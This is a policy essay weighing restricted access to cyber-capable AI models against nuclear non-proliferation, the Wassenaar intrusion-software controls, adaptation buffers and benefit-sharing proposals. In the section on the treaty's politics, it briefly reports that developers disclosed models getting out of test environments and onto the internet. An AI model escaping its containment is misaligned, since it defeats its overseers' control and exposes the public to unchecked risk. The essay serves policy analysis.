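The biggest difference is how quickly costs fall. The 1963 US study that listed eight possible nuclear states expected the cost of a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five, according to Asterisk. AI costs fall much further. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task may need a world-class computing cluster at first but run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount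 of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Their controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Diplomacy is slow compared with the pace at which AI models catch up with one another. McNamara estimates that governments took about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force. GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview's performance on some tasks in about four months.

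A weaker model can also do more harm than the nuclear comparison suggests. AI Frontiers argues that the value of a nuclear weapon is binary, because even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Keeping the best model from attackers is therefore not enough if the second-best can break into most hospitals. But outsiders can also do useful defensive work with a second-best model.

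### A danger that possession can repair

The case for unequal nuclear possession rests on the premise that each new owner makes the world more dangerous. A country's bomb may deter its enemies, but it does not dismantle their bombs. Each new insider with early access to a cyber-capable AI model also adds some danger, but removes some by using the model to find flaws so they can be patched. Once a flaw is patched, attackers cannot exploit it, whatever model they have.

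For a rough comparison using the invented figures from earlier sections, suppose a programme with 200 members considers admitting the hospital network, whose early access would spare 200,000 people from serious harm. At the same odds of a leak as before, admitting the network raises the chance of at least one intrusion over six months from 69.9% to 70.1%. This does more good than harm unless a leak would seriously harm more than about 110 million people. If the programme had only 50 members, the network would add more risk, and the threshold would be about 45 million.

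A leak might or might not do serious harm, so a careful gatekeeper could either grant or refuse a hospital access, and could change its mind if the hospital improved its security. No similar judgment applies to a sixth nuclear-armed state. People who cite the NPT to justify restricting access to AI therefore have to estimate how much good each excluded cyber defender would have done. The treaty's supporters rarely face that question, because nobody expects one country's bomb to make another country's power stations safer.

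### The politics behind the treaty

The NPT also had the support of the two strongest powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, which expected many more states to acquire nuclear weapons and worked together to prevent it. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, reports Boudreaux's argument that this cooperation became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping proliferation. He thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

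China and the United States have some reason to reach an agreement, since Chinese hospitals also run Linux and share its vulnerabilities. But Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian report on an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, points out that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to motivate one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that models got out of test environments and onto the internet, which alarmed Washington. But these incidents caused no large-scale damage and, according to the essay, are unlikely to sustain political pressure for controls.

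The nuclear record therefore gives little reason to expect that a given hacking ability can stay rare for decades. This is a strong argument against a permanent restriction but a much weaker one against Glasswing, which Anthropic designed to gain months.

### The controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to control hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that attempt is a closer precedent than the NPT. The Arrangement's 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) for which exporters need a licence. It cannot bind them, so each state applies the lists through its own law.

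After the Arab Spring, activists and researchers revealed that repressive governments had used Western spyware against dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the group to add two kinds of product to its list. The first, systems that monitor internet traffic, caused little argument. The second concerned "intrusion software", which the group defined as software that evades detection or defeats protective measures, and that either extracts data or makes a program run someone else's instructions.

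Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the Wassenaar group controlled the products that operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but tried to avoid controlling the software itself. According to Just Security, the negotiators were targeting commercial systems such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police, and did not mean to restrict the exploits that security researchers exchange.

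The wording covered both, because security products often change how another program runs, and penetration testers, like spies, use tools that break into systems. The problem became acute in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published its own draft rules. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the draft went further than Wassenaar required and further than Britain's version. Hinck reports that commercial penetration-testing products would have needed export licences, and that a researcher might have needed one to share an exploit with a foreign national.

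Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Martin and Willis (2015), of its legal and security teams, wrote that the rules could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations between engineers in different countries. They asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the product's maker, arguing that nobody should need a licence to get a bug fixed. The department received almost 300 comments and dropped the draft.

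Changing the international text took longer. American negotiators failed to get narrower wording in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The group replaced the broad description of the controlled products with one about "command and control" of intrusion software. It also exempted ordinary software updates, and technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States published rules based on the new text only in October 2021, eight years after the original decision.

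Those rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), let exporters send the listed products to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits for certain countries and for government customers. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without its owner's permission. This is a sensible dividing line, because an intruder may use the same tools as a penetration tester but lacks the owner's permission.

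The same department overlooked much of this in June 2026. Its directive on Mythos and Fable set restrictions by nationality, as parts of the 2015 draft had. An exemption for reporting and repairing flaws would have let foreign defenders continue at least some of their work.

Such an exemption is harder to apply to a model than to an ordinary tool. A company selling a spyware console can ask the buyer what it is for, but someone using a model can have it find a flaw, write an exploit and suggest a patch in one afternoon, and can decide between requests which of these to keep. The exemption would have to rely on monitoring what customers do with the model as well as on their promises about how they will use it.

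The controls also did little to stop the abuses that had prompted them. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, finds that the dispute over security research drew attention away from human rights in the United States for several years. Israel and China, both important in this market, are not members, though Israel adopted similar but weaker rules. Companies can also avoid strict rules by moving their offices. In 2023 a committee of the European Parliament found that several EU governments had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus in breach of EU law.

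Export controls would have a further gap if applied to AI models. SIPRI notes that they generally exempt public-domain software, and that authorities have difficulty seeing electronic transfers. A conventional export rule could therefore cover Mythos, whose developer vets its users, but miss an open-weight model that anyone can download, so the controls may work worst for the cyber-capable models that pose the greatest danger. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

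### Keep the capability scarce, or prepare for its spread

These failures leave open what governments should do instead. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, argued for keeping AI that could cause mass harm away from terrorists and other malicious groups. As Toner summarises their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their models' files from theft, and filters would stop the models from helping attackers.

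Their reasoning starts from premises that Toner mostly shares: AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, enough people would attempt them, society can't yet reliably stop them, and a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions. If all of that is true, waiting for defenders to catch up puts other people's lives at risk.

Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws strengthens this case in one respect, because some defenders may need years to catch up. Imperfect barriers can still help, since a gang that can't steal a model or get past its filters has to wait for another model. Protecting a model's files from theft also takes nothing away from outsiders, so any fair arrangement would probably include it.

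Toner objects to the aim of denying access indefinitely. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning the best models at any moment, from a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so controlling it would eventually mean supervising ordinary computers. She thinks the attempt would fail and would damage freedom.

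She would instead treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments would use it to help infrastructure operators rework their security, encourage new defensive tools and plan how an economy would recover from a major attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged such work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. They recommend it as a complement to restriction, which becomes less feasible as more developers appear and blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

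Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends, using limited restrictions to delay attackers' access to the capability and better forecasts to give defenders earlier warning. In the worked example, a warning that let insiders finish setting up before the model arrived would give them six months for repairs instead of five, and leave 14% of their flaws open at the end instead of 19%. Delaying attackers by a month would have the same effect on insiders, but a warning doesn't require denying anyone access.

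The two positions are closer than they sound. Toner supports keeping new models private for a while, and she reports that many people who call for non-proliferation say, when she questions them, that they want open releases delayed by only a year or two. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do if the delay ends before the repairs are finished. Supporters of non-proliferation would extend the restriction, but Toner would not count on that being possible. She admits that her approach may not prevent catastrophic attacks if AI advances very fast or if infrastructure operators prove unable to change.

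Her argument is stronger for cyber-capable models, because open-weight developers, not gatekeepers, decide when the restriction ends. But adaptation can also be unfair. A water company has to rebuild its defences because a developer abroad has built a powerful model. Unless the developer or a government helps to pay, people who had no part in creating the danger will bear most of the cost of preparing for it.

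### The treaty's terms and their equivalents

The NPT is useful as a moral model mainly because it states what each side gives and gets. The table compares the treaty's main terms with their nearest equivalents in restricted access to AI.

| NPT term | Equivalent for AI access | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states | Rule for admitting insiders | Exists for developers' programmes; the government's criteria are secret |
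| Promise by other states not to build the bomb (Article II) | Promise by outsiders not to build or spread a comparable model | Missing |
| Inspections (Article III) | Audits of insiders | Partial: developers set conditions and monitor use |
| Help with peaceful technology (Article IV) | Defensive help for outsiders | Exists in part, mostly as voluntary gifts |
| Negotiations on disarmament (Article VI) | Promise to end the privilege | Missing, though access has widened |
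| Withdrawal on three months' notice | Building or downloading one's own model | Available without notice; few can build, many can download |

Outsiders are better off than non-nuclear states in one respect, because an organisation that fails Anthropic's checks can improve its security and reapply. But an insider can lose access overnight, whereas France's status as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT is secure. Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) think that scholars of nuclear disarmament should pay attention to Europe's loss of access in June. CEPA considers the resulting doubts about American suppliers justified.

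Government involvement makes admission even less predictable. According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, the White House in April opposed a plan to expand Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 120. It cited the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more members without slowing the service for federal agencies. No law gave it a veto. On the second point, the government had a conflict of interest in deciding who else should get access, because it already had access itself and admitting others could slow its own service.

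By July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) was describing Washington as deciding which allies may use such models. Lawfare doubts that a review with "unknown standards, obscure rules, and contested legal authority" will reliably improve safety. The NPT's cut-off date is arbitrary, but unlike the review's standards, it is set out in a text that every government can read.

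Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors mostly examine states without nuclear weapons. With restricted AI access, the developer audits the users who have the tool, which is fairer because misuse is most likely among them. But the developer has a conflict of interest that the IAEA doesn't, because it chose those users, earns money from selling to many of them and would be embarrassed to find misuse.

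Organizations without early access do get help, and in practice it may be worth more to a hospital than Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been to many non-nuclear states. But Article IV is a formal commitment that Egypt or Brazil can cite at a conference, and these organizations have no comparable commitment to cite if the help stops.

Restricted access to AI has no equivalent of Article VI. Access to Mythos widened during 2026, but no gatekeeper has promised that access to each new model will widen in the same way. The missing promise matters less for any single model than it does for the bomb, because a rival eventually catches up and the privilege fades without anyone having to give it up. It matters more over a sequence of models. If the same organisations come first every time, their short privileges amount to a permanent one. Article VI would then be the right term to borrow,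 as a duty to work towards an arrangement in which nobody always comes first.

The most important moral difference is that outsiders such as the EU have made no promise about AI. Non-nuclear states agreed not to build the bomb, so those that secretly try to are breaking their word. If the EU built a model as capable as Mythos, or Indonesia downloaded one, a gatekeeper couldn't accuse either of breaking an agreement, because nobody offered them one. They might still act wrongly by handling the model carelessly. Because outsiders have not promised restraint, their claim to receive help has to rest on the risk they bear.

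### Exchanging restraint for benefits

Several writers have proposed making the bargain explicit. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to international rules on nuclear energy. Under the proposal, member states would regulate the most advanced AI on their territory and share its benefits widely, especially with states that would otherwise gain little. They would also deny non-members advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the files of dangerous models, to stop them from undercutting the arrangement.

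The benefits compensate states for accepting regulation, and the export controls give them a reason to stay in the arrangement. O'Keefe lists subsidised use of AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash as possible benefits, and he wants the recipients to lead in deciding which would attract them.

National governments would enforce common standards through their own laws. Experts from an international body would inspect, members would review one another, and powerful members would use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct failures. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the best hardware and software.

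Later proposals also rely on the threat of denying access, but they would carry it out in different ways. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes referring serious or repeated violations to a multilateral body, and offenders could lose access to shared computing power. It concedes that the body could not impose export controls itself and would depend, as the IAEA does, on states to impose them together.

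The United States once planned to rank countries without this kind of negotiated exchange. The Carnegie Endowment described a rule, due to take effect in May 2025, that divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, and a large group in between. It covered advanced chips and the storage of powerful models' files. The US government wrote the rule alone and rescinded it before it took full effect. The middle group would have had more reason to cooperate with an agreement it had helped negotiate, and such an agreement might have been harder for one government to drop.

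States have good reasons to be wary even of a negotiated deal. O'Keefe admits that many in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short of their aims. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that a club of advanced states may deepen the division between rich and poor countries. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* adds that permanent members of the Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from punishment, and the United States could probably do the same in a scheme that depended on American chips. The rules are also unlikely to bind governments that build their own military AI as firmly as they bind companies.

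Sharing the benefits also requires trust, because either the supplier or the recipient has to risk being cheated. A state that receives chips or a model's files can keep them and leave the arrangement, as O'Keefe warns. If it can only use a model on someone else's computers, the supplier can cut off access, as happened to foreign users in June.

Cybersecurity partly avoids this problem, because some of the most useful benefits are hard to turn into weapons or take back. If relations break down, patches and new control equipment at a waterworks stay in place, and trained technicians keep their skills. A bargain that gave outsiders mainly repairs, equipment and training would leave them with something if it collapsed, and would give a state that withdrew little help in attacking others. It would not give outsiders early warning of the next model, so testing bodies would also have to share their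 results.

It is less clear what outsiders would offer in return. Most states can't build a model like Mythos, so their promise not to build one is worth little to a gatekeeper. Outsiders could protect the copies and logins they receive, stop smugglers from re-exporting chips, and prosecute criminal hackers. These services would be useful, but none would prolong the head start if a Chinese company released an equally capable open-weight model.

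Defenders would therefore benefit most from restraint by China, but the proposals are weakest at securing it. O'Keefe builds his scheme around the United States and its democratic allies and leaves open whether other states could join. He notes that China is trying to develop its own chip industry. If it succeeds, expulsion will no longer be much of a threat.

A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. Klyman and Piliero recommend limiting behaviour where governments can't contain a technology, and cite the pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Developers in both countries could agree to wait a fixed number of months before publishing the files of a model above a certain level of cyber ability. In return, defenders on both sides would get early patches and warnings. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has already delayed a release,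 holding GLM-5.3 back for two weeks while vetted partners examined it. Each side would still have to trust the other to report the flaws it found rather than save the best ones for its spies.
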